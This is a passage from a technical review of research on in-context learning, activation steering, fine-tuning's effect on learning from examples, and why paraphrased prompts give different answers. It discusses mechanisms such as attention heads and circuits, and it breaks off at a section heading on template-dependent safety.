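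Linear regression shows why. Suppose a prompt contains $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$. Each $x_i$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and $y_i = \theta \cdot x_i$ plus some noise, where $\theta$ is a hidden list of coefficients that defines the task. The model must predict $y$ for a new input $x$. Gradient descent could start from the guess $\hat\theta = 0$ and lower the average squared error on the examples. One step of size $\eta$ gives

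$$\hat\theta = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i, \qquad \hat\theta\cdot x = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

The prediction is a weighted sum of the examples' answers, with more weight on examples whose inputs resemble the new one. *Linear attention*, which leaves out the softmax, can compute this sum exactly. Its attention weight for example $i$ is $x_i \cdot x$, and the value it copies is $y_i$. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, pretraining a linear attention layer on long prompts from random tasks leads to this formula with $\eta = n/(n+1)$.

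The argument that in-context learning is gradient descent assumes attention without a softmax, a linear task, and pretraining on prompts of the same kind as the test. Language models have softmax attention and MLP layers, and they learn from ordinary text. The argument therefore shows that attention can carry out gradient descent, but not that pretrained language models do. The gradient step in the argument also sums over the examples, so their order doesn't change the result. If order does affect a real model's output, that is evidence against the claim that the model carries out exactly this step.

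Function vectors are a further difficulty because, in most of Yin and Steinhardt's models, adding one to prompts with shuffled answers restored most of the accuracy that correct examples give. A function vector specifies the task but not the answers, so the model must already have been able to do the task. The examples had helped it identify the task, whereas in the regression the examples have to supply the coefficients.

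### Examples and steering as changes in one belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat examples as evidence about which behaviour the prompt calls for. Adding a steering vector shifts the same belief, but does so regardless of the evidence. They write the log-odds of a target behaviour as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

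where $b$ is the model's starting inclination, $m$ is the strength of the steering and $N$ is the number of examples. The numbers $a$ and $\gamma$ set how much steering and examples count, and $\alpha$ makes each new example count for less than the one before.

If $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the probability of the behaviour without steering is 12% after 4 examples, 50% after 16 and 88% after 36. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, the probability reaches 50% after 4 examples. A small change in the steering or the number of examples can therefore switch the behaviour when the probability is near 50%.

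The researchers tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. The prompt contained up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered in character, followed by a new statement and the question of whether the model would say it. At steering strengths left out of the fitting, the average probabilities predicted by the formula had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured ones. The formula also predicted how many examples would switch the model to the persona, with a correlation of 0.97.

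The formula shows that prompts and changes to activations can be interchangeable ways of producing the same behaviour, at least for a choice between two answers. But its close fit to smooth averages does not show that the model computes a belief in this way. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, broke down at high strengths and had no clear effect in some models.

Bigelow and colleagues did not fine-tune any models, but an earlier result shows that fine-tuning can change more than $b$, the model's starting inclination. After Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on classification, examples in the prompt made it worse at choosing the ending of a passage. If training had changed only $b$, the examples should have helped, and enough of them should have brought back the old behaviour. Training must also have changed how the model uses examples, which would correspond to a change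 in $\gamma$.

### What each method infers from the same facts

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash new information either by fine-tuning it on a dataset or by putting the dataset in the prompt. They then asked it questions whose answers followed from the data but did not appear in it.

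One dataset has 3,600 training examples about fictional celebrities. For some of these celebrities, the name always comes before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington directed" a film. The test gives the description and asks the model to choose among four names. The model was right nearly every time with the dataset in its prompt, but its accuracy was close to zero after fine-tuning.

The training objective helps to explain the failure, because fine-tuning on "name, then description" rewards predicting the description from the name but not the reverse. When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can attend to both parts. But the tuned model's accuracy was near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so something also pushed it away from the right answers. It always chose names that had come last in other training examples, which resembles the bias towards a whole set of new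 answers that Palit and colleagues found in forgetting. A test that offered only names that had never come last would show whether fine-tuning had taught the model anything about the reversed facts.

The advantage of in-context learning was smaller elsewhere:

- **Invented comparisons.** The data contained 100 statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the test asked about the reverse. In-context learning was still better, but by less. It also did much worse on the celebrity data when nonsense words replaced the names, so unfamiliar words may have been part of the problem.
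- **Syllogisms.** From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to infer that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, and in-context learning did much better still.
- **A network of related facts.** The data described 110 categories of animals and objects in made-up words. Fine-tuning alone led to some correct reversals here, perhaps because other facts supported the same conclusion. When the data gave only one fact about a category, in-context learning hardly helped.

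On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller Gemini model did better after fine-tuning than with the data in its prompt. When the researchers taught an invented mathematical procedure, in-context learning was generally better with few examples, but only fine-tuning improved with more.

Lampinen and colleagues then used in-context learning to improve fine-tuning. They prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence, or to draw conclusions from a document with the rest of the dataset in view, and added the results to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then did about as well on the reversed celebrity facts as the model with the data in its prompt, and it often did better on the other tests. The prompt for rewriting sentences used examples to ask for reversals, so the training data now contained many of the inferences that the test required. The better results therefore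 do not mean that fine-tuning had begun to generalise differently. The method does the computation for these inferences once, at training time, instead of each time someone asks a question.

The reversals are also evidence against the simplest version of the gradient-descent account. If in-context learning amounted to a few ordinary training steps on the prompt's text, it should fail where fine-tuning fails. Lampinen and colleagues cite earlier studies that also found differences between in-context and in-weights learning, including one by Shen, Mishra and Khashabi on pretrained transformers. Attention might still run gradient descent on some smaller internal problem, but that would explain little about how in-context learning compares with fine-tuning.

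### Fine-tuning that unlocks recall from examples

Fine-tuning can also create an ability to learn from the prompt. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts such as "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," which a model should continue with "Greece". The model has to infer from the examples that the prompt is about countries, and then recall from pretraining that the Parthenon is in Greece.

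They pretrained a two-layer transformer on facts about 256 invented subjects with eight attributes each. Each subject was separated from its attribute by 80 filler tokens, whose pattern indicated which kind of attribute would follow, just as "is located in" indicates a place. The transformer learned the facts but got almost none of the example prompts right, because these had no filler. After fine-tuning on example prompts for half of the subjects, it could also answer those for the other half. It also succeeded after fine-tuning on prompts with one to five filler tokens, although the test prompts had none.

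The transformer did not learn the facts about the held-out subjects during fine-tuning, so it must have learned them during pretraining. Fine-tuning gave it a new way to retrieve them, which is the opposite of losing access to them.

To explain this, Vasudeva and colleagues constructed a one-layer model in which two heads vote on the answer. The *relation head* supports every attribute of the right kind. The *subject head* opposes every attribute that does not belong to the subject. For the Parthenon and a prompt about countries, the votes are:

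| Possible answer | Relation head | Subject head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Italy | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5th century BC | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1st century AD | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Before fine-tuning, the relation head relies on an explicit word for the relation. After fine-tuning, it attends to the answers in the examples, here "Canada" and "Italy", and promotes everything of the same kind, in this case countries. The subject head now attends to the last subject in the prompt, but the facts it stores do not change. The model can therefore answer about the Parthenon even if the Parthenon was not in the fine-tuning data, as long as "Greece" appeared there as the answer for another subject. Under simplifying assumptions, the researchers prove that one or two gradient steps on each set of weights are enough to produce this change.

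The two-layer transformer also developed something like function vectors. After fine-tuning, its activations formed a separate cluster for each kind of attribute, and the clusters became tighter with more examples. Replacing the activation for one kind with the average for another moved the answer towards the second kind. In this model, fine-tuning built the component that the model then used for in-context learning.

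Language models may not need fine-tuning to learn to use examples in a prompt. The pretraining sequences in the experiment never listed several subjects together, but ordinary text often does. The Pythia and GPT-2 models that Yin and Steinhardt tested had learned to use examples through pretraining alone.

### How fine-tuning can destroy in-context learning

Lee and colleagues use the regression task to work out when fine-tuning has the opposite effect. They fine-tune a linear attention layer, pretrained on random tasks, on one target task, $\theta_0$, with prompts that contain the new input $x$ but no examples. A developer might do this to avoid paying for long prompts.

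If the inputs are independent with variance 1, we can write the layer's prediction as

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} \left(v\cdot x_i + u\,y_i\right)\left(q + k\,x_i\cdot x\right)$$

The last term of the sum is the new input, $x_{n+1} = x$, with its unknown answer set to zero. The first bracket is what the layer copies from each position, and $v$ and $u$ belong to the *value matrix*. The second bracket is the attention weight, and $q$ and $k$ belong to the query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends.

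Pretraining gives $v = 0$, $u = 1$, $q = 0$ and $k = 1$, which again produces the gradient-descent formula. The layer predicts correctly when the prompt contains enough examples, but with no examples it predicts zero for every input, because nothing in the prompt indicates the task.

**Fine-tuning all the weights** can lead to $v = \theta_0$, $q = 1$ and $k = 0$. Without examples, the prediction is then $\theta_0 \cdot x$, which is perfect. But with $k = 0$, the layer gives every position the same weight. With $n$ examples, their contributions average out to about zero, and the new input contributes only $1/(n+1)$ of the right answer, or a tenth when there are nine examples. Adding many examples therefore makes the prediction worse even on the target task, and no choice of examples can fix this.

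**Fine-tuning only the value matrix** keeps $k = 1$. The best solution is $v = \theta_0/(d+4)$, which without examples predicts

$$\hat y = \theta_0\cdot x\;\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{d+4}$$

The squared length $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is $d$ on average but varies between inputs, so the prediction is sometimes too large and sometimes too small. As a result, a fraction $2/(d+4)$ of the task signal (the part of $y$ that the task determines) is unexplained. With many examples, the layer gives the right answer plus a small unwanted term, $\theta_0\cdot x/(d+4)$, which leaves $1/(d+4)^2$ of the signal unexplained.

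Training the value matrix on prompts with and without examples also adjusts $u$ to cancel the unwanted term. This works perfectly for the target task but worsens predictions for tasks that differ from it.

For $d = 20$, the percentages of the task signal left unexplained are:

| Training | Target task, no examples | Target task, many examples | Opposite task ($-\theta_0$), many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
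| Pretraining only | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| All weights, no examples | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Value matrix, no examples | 8.3 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Value matrix, with and without examples | 8.3 | 0 | 0.69 |

The figures for "many examples" are limits that the layer approaches slowly. When $d = 20$ and there is no noise, the pretrained layer needs 20 examples to do better than with none. With 100 examples, it still leaves about 21% of the signal unexplained.

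Full fine-tuning causes erosion in the strict sense, because the weights no longer compare the examples with the new input. In this layer, perfect accuracy without examples requires this loss, since any remaining dependence on $\lVert x\rVert^2$ causes errors. A transformer with many heads could in principle store the new task in some heads and keep comparing examples in others. Lee and colleagues found similar trends in a layer with two heads, but such a layer is much simpler than a language model.

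### Testing the prediction on language models

Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with LoRA on 1,000 humanities questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first without examples in the prompt and then with seven:

| Matrices trained | Humanities | Science and maths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 / 70.1 | 70.7 / 71.8 |
| Query, key and value | 69.3 / 66.1 | 68.3 / 66.7 |
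| Value only | 70.2 / 67.8 | 65.2 / 71.4 |
| Value only, with and without examples | 69.6 / 68.4 | 52.3 / 65.3 |
| Query only | 66.1 / 68.6 | 67.4 / 71.2 |
| Key only | 66.4 / 69.1 | 70.8 / 74.1 |

The first four rows broadly follow the theory. Training all three matrices improved humanities answers without examples but made answers with examples worse. Training only the value matrix gave a similar improvement and did less damage. Adding examples to the training helped a little more on humanities but hurt science and maths.

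The support is weak, however. Training only the value matrix lowered the humanities score by 2.4 points when the prompt included examples, compared with 4.1 points for training all three matrices. The whole test had 1,000 questions in four categories, so if the categories were equally large, the difference between the two losses is about four questions. The paper's standard errors measure variation across repeated runs on the same questions, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

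The last two rows fit the theory less well. The theory attributes the damage to changes in the query and key matrices, but training either one alone reduced accuracy on humanities questions with examples in the prompt less than training the value matrix did. Those two models also learned less of the new task, which may explain the smaller loss. A fair comparison would stop training each model at the same accuracy on the new task, measured without examples.

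When estimating how many words a question contains, a task the model could not do beforehand, the value-only version got 47.8% right with seven examples and the fully trained version got 46.6%. Lee and colleagues consider this difference too small to be conclusive.

Cho and colleagues found a larger drop in performance when they trained models on prompts that contained examples. Ordinary fine-tuning on the final answers raised the in-context accuracy of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model from 75.3% to 82.1% on the kind of task it had trained on, but lowered it to 62.2% on other tasks. Their attention-based method reached 79.6% on the trained kind of task and 65.0% on the others. Training a model to use examples of one kind of task can therefore make it worse at using examples of other tasks, as Lee and colleagues predict for training on prompts that contain examples.

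### Attention that responds to examples without using them

He and Hu (2026), in *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, tested how reliably one can detect such damage by checking whether attention still responds to the examples. They gave Llama-2-7B the same question after correctly labelled examples and after examples with shuffled labels, then measured the distance between the last token's attention weights in the two prompts. The distance is zero if the weights are identical and reaches its maximum, $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.414$, if all the attention goes to one token in the first prompt and to a different one in the second.

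The researchers trained four versions of the model for 5,000 steps on the same instruction data. In one version, the loss also rewarded a larger distance. They compared this measure with the *gap*, the number of percentage points by which accuracy with correct labels exceeds accuracy with wrong ones. They measured the gap on ordinary multiple-choice questions and on a task with two classes and arbitrary labels, which a model can learn only from the examples:

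| Version | Attention distance | Gap on ordinary questions | Gap with arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.516 | – | 30.6 |
| All weights trained | 0.500 | 3.5 | 18.8 |
| Attention frozen | 0.492 | 2.5 | 30.2 |
| MLP layers frozen | 0.482 | 0.5 | 27.5 |
| Larger distance rewarded | 1.413 | −1.0 | 35.2 |

Rewarding the model for a larger distance raised the distance almost to its maximum, but the model still gained nothing from correct labels on ordinary questions. After training, the token that received the most attention was a label in only 26% of cases, down from 58% before training, and was more often punctuation or other text from the examples. Accuracy on MMLU also fell from 37.1% to 27.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

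The model could still learn in context, because its gap with arbitrary labels was the largest of all. The gap on ordinary questions was close to zero in every trained version. The result shows that attention can respond much more strongly to the examples without a matching improvement in how the model uses them.

The version with all weights trained in the ordinary way comes closer to showing a hidden loss. Its attention distance barely changed, from 0.516 to 0.500, while its gap with arbitrary labels fell from 30.6 to 18.8 points. It may have used the examples less even though its attention responded to them much as before. But the 95% confidence intervals for the two gaps overlap slightly (23–38 and 12–26 points), and He and Hu trained most versions only once.

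## Why prompts with the same meaning give different answers

A model can answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another that means the same thing. The weights are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how they process slightly different text. There are three main explanations. The two wordings may activate the same circuit to different degrees, they may lead the model to use different circuits, or a small difference between the inputs may grow as it passes through the layers.

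### How large the effect can be

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Later models also show large effects. Su and colleagues tested 30 different characters as separators between the examples in a prompt, and GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU ranged from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?". The usual effect is smaller than this range suggests. The average was 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the score for "?" alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Larger models were not always less sensitive to format. On common-sense questions, the spread was 29 points for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and 40 points for the version with 70 billion.

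Spaces and capital letters can change some answers. Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *When Format Changes Meaning*, made eight versions of each prompt by adding or removing spaces and by writing labels such as "Question" in capitals. They called a question inconsistent if its eight answers were not all the same. On common-sense questions without examples in the prompt, 7% were inconsistent for GPT-4o and 10% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On maths problems that the models solved step by step, the figures were 13% and 75%. Three people also answered true-or-false questions in all eight formats. Two almost never changed an answer, and the third was just as inconsistent when the format stayed the same.

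Sometimes a new wording changes the form of the answer. In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) tested five small models from 2025 on tasks that called for a fixed form of answer, such as a bare label. When the content of the request was reworded, the models often stopped answering in that form, even though they always chose the most likely token. A strict scorer could mark such an answer wrong even if its content is right.

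GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other models are smaller, so these figures do not show how sensitive the frontier models of late 2026 are.

### The same heads, activated more or less strongly

When two answers have similar logits, as in the earlier example of "apple" and "computer", a small shift in the logits changes which one the model outputs. Rewording the prompt could cause that shift by activating the task's circuit slightly less.

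In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such a circuit. They compared prompts that give an instruction, such as "The antonym of push is", with prompts that give examples, such as "narrow: wide; avoid: confront; push:". Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on antonyms varied by up to a factor of four between prompts.

To find the heads that represent a task, the researchers used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final matrix to a vector from the middle of the network and lists the tokens with the highest scores. For some heads, called *lexical task heads*, those tokens describe the task. On "The capital city of Japan is", one head in layer 16 produces "cities" and "towns". It also produces "cities" on "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", which doesn't contain the word "city", so it is not just copying from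 the prompt. On questions about which company makes a product, the same head produces "companies".

The researchers wrote a list of descriptive words for each of 17 simple tasks. A head counts as a lexical task head for one prompt if at least one of its top ten tokens is on the list. It counts for a whole prompting style if this happens on at least 10% of the prompts that the model answered correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, instructions and examples shared 73% of these heads on average. But the 10% threshold is low, so a head can qualify for both styles even if its top tokens describe the task far more often in one.

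The researchers then tested whether the heads have the same function in both prompt styles, instructions and examples. They averaged each head's output over many prompts, which removes any particular answer, and copied the averages into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". When they scaled up the averages, the model often gave the capital. Averages from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts, whereas averages from prompts about currencies did not help with capitals. Depending on the task, the heads recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, so other components must account for most of the performance on tasks near the lower end.

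Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of these heads, and more strongly, than prompts that failed. Adding examples to a prompt also increased the number of active heads and the size of their outputs, and in 14 of the 17 tasks accuracy rose with them. That correlation alone is weak evidence that the heads improve accuracy, because extra examples could improve it in some other way and activate the heads as a side effect.

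The best evidence comes from repairing failed prompts. Yang and colleagues replaced the lexical task heads' outputs on these prompts with scaled-up averages from successful ones, which corrected some of the answers. With this change, more *retrieval heads*, whose top tokens are the answer itself, produced the right answer, and they added more to its logit. The lexical task heads therefore seem to specify what to look up, and the retrieval heads then fetch it.

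However, adding a strong task signal could make a prompt succeed even if it had failed for a different reason, just as adding a function vector can help a model that has forgotten nothing. A more direct test would be to weaken the heads on successful prompts to the level seen in failed ones and check whether the same mistakes appear.

Activation can also fall because the prompt suggests another task. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge", because North Korea could be either the maker or the country of the Hwasong-6, a missile. Prompts with this example activated the heads for companies less and the heads for countries more. In another task, the model had to pick the even number from a pair. Its accuracy was 94% with clear examples and 0% when the even number always came first. Those examples also fit "pick the first number",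 so the two prompts do not mean the same thing. The experiment shows how tasks compete inside a model, but it does not explain why true paraphrases get different answers.

Su and colleagues' study of separators also fits this explanation. On a task that required looking up an entry in the prompt, they found that the model attended more to the tokens needed for the answer when the prompt used a better separator. Naming the separator in the prompt raised the MMLU score of a Qwen model with seven billion parameters by 14.2 points.

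### Different heads for instructions and examples

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this one. They extended function vectors, which researchers normally extract from examples, to instructions. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they broke each prompt by replacing the instruction with irrelevant text of similar probability, such as a passage from an encyclopaedia or the instruction for another task. They then selected heads in the usual way.

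In the best models, adding an instruction's function vector to a prompt with no instruction or examples raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. But the heads behind these vectors were mostly different from those behind the vectors for examples. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had only four in common in the Llama-3.1-8B models and seven in the Llama-3.2-3B models. That is still more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average.

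Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone, as we would expect if they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit may come just from a stronger intervention.

The 73% overlap and the four shared heads out of 20 can both be correct for the same model, because the two studies select different heads. Davidson and colleagues rank heads by how much their outputs improve the answer, while Yang and colleagues select heads whose outputs translate into words for the task, whether or not they improve the answer. When Yang and colleagues compared their heads with the top 20 function-vector heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two sets were largely separate.

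They may also describe successive stages. An instruction names the task, whereas the model has to infer it from examples, so the early processing should differ even if both lead to the same description of the task. Davidson and colleagues' results offer some support for this, since the few shared heads tended to lie in later layers, where their outputs for instructions and examples were also more alike. Neither study tested the order directly. If the heads that matter only for instructions come first, removing them should deactivate the lexical task heads when the prompt is an instruction but not when it consists of examples.

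### Several circuits within one task

Instructions and examples engage some different components, which is unsurprising given how different they look. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found separate circuits for prompts that differ much less. They revisited indirect object identification, where the model must complete a sentence with the name that appears only once.

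Their method traces a circuit for one prompt at a time by asking why each head attends where it does. Before the softmax, the score that determines how much token $d$ attends to token $s$ is

$$x_d^\top\, \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot x_s)$$

where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the tokens' vectors and $\Omega$ is a matrix built from the head's query and key weights. The right side splits that matrix into pairs of directions, $u_k$ and $v_k$, each with a strength $\sigma_k$. A pair contributes strongly when one token's vector points along $u_k$ and the other's along $v_k$, so it works like a lock and key. A *signal* is what one earlier component writes along one of these directions. The researchers remove the most important signals until the head stops attending to the token, and the removed signals become the edges of the circuit. They start with the components that directly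 affect the answer's logit and work backwards. This takes one run of the model and no corrupted prompt.

The prompts varied in the order of the names and used 15 surface wordings. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is the first name. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", it is the second. The circuits in GPT-2 small formed two clean clusters by name order, and the wording made little difference. Pythia-160M had many smaller clusters that followed the wording.

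In GPT-2, the same Name Mover head copies the answer in both clusters, but it responds to different signals in each. When the answer comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a feature that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the answer comes first, that feature doesn't help, and the head relies on more general cues about repetition and sentence structure. These descriptions are only suggestive. In a statistical test, 63% of GPT-2's signals had a description that fitted the texts that activated them better than it fitted random texts.

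Comparing only which heads the prompts use would have missed most of this difference. Franco and colleagues compared circuits by their edges and the directions those edges use, so two prompts can involve the same heads and still have very different circuits. Similarly, in a multilingual model, prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese used many of the same components but partly different signals. The shared heads in Yang and colleagues' study could also receive different inputs from instructions than from examples.

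However, this experiment doesn't show that using a different circuit changes the answer. The researchers traced only prompts that the models answered correctly, so every circuit they found produced a correct answer. To connect the clusters with prompt sensitivity, they would need to trace failed prompts too. They could then replace the signals in a failed prompt with those from a successful one and see whether the answer changes.

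### Small differences that grow through the layers

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu look for a cause that does not depend on any particular circuit. Let $h$ be the model's vector at the last token in some layer, and $\Delta h$ the difference between that vector under two wordings. If $p$ is the probability of the right answer, then for small differences

$$|\Delta \log p| \;\lesssim\; \lVert \nabla_h \log p\rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h\rVert$$

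The first factor on the right measures how steeply the log-probability changes as $h$ moves, and the second is the distance between the two vectors. Their product is the largest change that distance could cause, reached only if the difference between the vectors points in the steepest direction. If the slope is 0.1 and the distance is 20, the log-probability can change by up to 2. If the difference is at right angles to the steepest direction, the log-probability hardly changes.

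Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 models with up to four billion weights, using 12 templates for multiple-choice questions. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The slope became gentler, but not enough to compensate, so the bound rose. An image classifier, by contrast, moved pictures of the same class closer together through much of the network. Liu and Chu argue that language models are sensitive to wording because they move equivalent prompts farther apart.

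The rising bound is weaker evidence than it seems. Each prompt has only one final probability for the answer, so the left side of the inequality is the same at every layer, and a bound that rises from layer to layer becomes less informative. The growing distance is also hard to interpret, because vectors in the residual stream usually get longer as components add to them, and the distance between two vectors can then grow even if the angle between them stays the same. The researchers scaled every vector to the same length for the image classifier, but apparently not for the language model, because a distance of 70 would be impossible between vectors scaled that way.

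They also found that models with a higher average bound were more sensitive to wording than others in the same family, but each family contained only two or three models.

Liu and Chu got more direct evidence by intervening on a model. They ran it on one wording, replaced its vector at a chosen layer with the vector from the other wording, and let the run continue. In a four-billion-weight Qwen model, the average difference in log-probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they made the replacement a quarter of the way through the layers, to 1.06 halfway and to 0.73 at three-quarters. Some reduction is almost guaranteed, since replacing the vector just before the output would remove the difference entirely.

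Replacing the vectors a quarter of the way through the model still left two-thirds of the original difference. The researchers cannot have replaced the vectors at every token, because the two runs would then have been identical. The remaining difference must come from tokens they left alone, whose information reaches the last token in later layers. Much of the sensitivity therefore seems to depend on what later attention heads read from the rest of the prompt, and not only on a small early difference growing at the last token.

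How far an edit moves the vectors also seems to be a poor guide to whether it changes the answer. In Liu and Chu's experiments, typing errors usually moved the vectors most, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. But *When Do LLM Agents Treat Surface Noise Differently from Semantic Noise?* (2026) found that, in agents based on ten language models, paraphrases and synonyms changed final answers more often than formatting and reordering did, by an average of 19.7 percentage points for edits of similar severity. The two studies used different models and tasks, so comparing them is not a direct test, but it suggests that the direction of a change matters as much as its size.

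Kang and colleagues varied only the formatting of prompts given to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Formats that differed in more ways produced vectors that were further apart, with rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.92 in the best layer for each task. Pairs of formats with more distant vectors also gave the same answer less often (correlations of −0.31 to −0.64). Kang and colleagues conclude that formatting makes the representations unstable, which then makes the answers inconsistent. But they did not intervene on the representations, so each extra formatting change could have increased the distance and altered the answer through separate mechanisms.

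The link between distance and changed answers was strongest in the middle layers, typically layers 10 to 18 of 32. This does not fit simple growth very well, because a difference that kept growing through to the output should predict changed answers best in the late layers. Something in the middle layers may instead convert a difference in format into a difference in how the model handles the question. So a difference could both grow through the layers and change a circuit's activation. For example, a stray space could create a tiny difference that spreads to other tokens and eventually weakens the heads that represent the task.

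The model also tended to be more consistent when it was more confident, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.67 in 13 of 17 cases. This is consistent with answers changing when the model rates the options almost equally. All three explanations allow for such changes, so the correlations don't help us choose between them.

### Comparing 9.8 with 9.11

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, traced one such failure through a model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 9.11 to "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" in its official chat format, but 9.8 in a plainer format. The paper is inconsistent about the plainer format, because the main text lists "Q: … A:" prompts among those that fail, while an appendix gives them as the format that works.

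Copying a whole layer's activations from the successful run into the failed one produced gibberish. Copying only the attention output of layer 10 corrected the answer in all 1,000 trials, and copying it from the failed run into the successful one caused the error. The model always chose the most likely token, so each trial repeated much the same calculation and running many of them adds little evidence. Still, the intervention shows that attention in this layer can determine the answer.

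The case mostly supports the idea that one circuit is activated to different degrees. A search for circuits found the same main edges in the successful and failed runs. Sandoval also used a sparse autoencoder and found that 16 of the 20 features compared at layer 10 were active in both runs. Two features that seemed to detect question-and-answer formatting were about 1.5 times as active in the failed run. Sandoval suggests that they overrode the features for comparing numbers, but did not test this by changing individual features. At layer 7, however, the runs shared only two of 20 features, and their predictions did not clearly separate until layer 25.

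Other parts of the study are harder to believe. Copying any eight of the layer's 16 even-numbered heads reportedly fixed the error, while copying only seven of them, or any number of odd-numbered heads, never did. Sandoval infers that transformers may divide work between even and odd heads. But the numbering is arbitrary, since swapping the query and output weights of an even and an odd head that share keys and values doesn't change the model's output.

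The repair also worked for only one comparison in one model. Sandoval tried five pairs of numbers, and the model made the error on only two. The intervention corrected the error for 9.8 and 9.11 but not for 10.9 and 10.11, although Sandoval claims success on 80% of the pairs. The layer used for the repair is within the range where Kang and colleagues found the strongest link between format and changed answers in the same model.

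## How fine-tuning ties behaviour to the training prompt

Developers often write every fine-tuning example in the same template. For example, they might train a model to judge film reviews with prompts such as "Review: The plot drags. Sentiment:". A user might later ask, "Did the person who wrote 'The plot drags' like the film?"

The model could learn to judge sentiment whenever someone asks for it, or only when a prompt contains "Review:" and "Sentiment:". Both rules give the same answer on every training example, so they have the same training loss. Which one the model learns depends on other things, such as its starting weights and the variety of the training prompts.

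### A toy model of general and template-specific learning

An invented model shows why variety matters. Suppose training can raise the logit of the right answer by $u$ on all prompts, and by a further $v_j$ on prompts in template $j$. The loss depends only on the sum $u + v_j$. If both start at zero and the data use $m$ templates equally often, every example pushes $u$ up, but only one in $m$ pushes up a given $v_j$. So $v_j = u/m$, and the share of the learning that carries over to a new template is

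$$\frac{u}{u+v_j} = \frac{m}{m+1}$$

The share is 50% with one template, 75% with three and 90% with nine. Real networks are less regular, and a template that strongly affects the activations could take a larger share. But gradient descent can evidently learn both rules at once.

### Answering trivia with "True" or "False"

Sometimes a model applies the training format to tasks it doesn't fit. In *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) trained mT5, an older Google model with 13 billion weights, to say whether one sentence follows from another, with "True" and "False" as the only possible answers. After 300 training steps, 90% of the model's answers to trivia questions were "True" or "False", although each prompt included a worked example. After 500 steps, it gave one of these two answers to more than 99% of requests for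 a German translation.

Wang, Si and colleagues call this *format specialisation*. To find out when it happens, they shuffled the training labels so that the model could learn only the format. At the first step, the gradient from the shuffled data pointed in almost the same direction as the gradient from the unshuffled data (a cosine similarity near 1). By step 400, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2. Some drop was inevitable, because once the model always answers "True" or "False", it has no more format to learn from the shuffled labels. The result supports the view that models learn the format first, but it does not show that format and content depend on separate components.

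Their remedy has two stages. First they freeze the model and train a *soft prompt*, a short series of vectors placed before the input. Then they freeze the soft prompt and train the model with it attached. Since the format is learned first, most of it should end up in the soft prompt, which a developer can remove for other tasks. The resulting models did about as well on the trained task as ordinary fine-tuned ones and kept much more of their ability to learn from examples. Training on English–French translation also improved translation between other languages. LoRA was much less effective than a soft prompt in the first stage.

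### Safety that depends on the template

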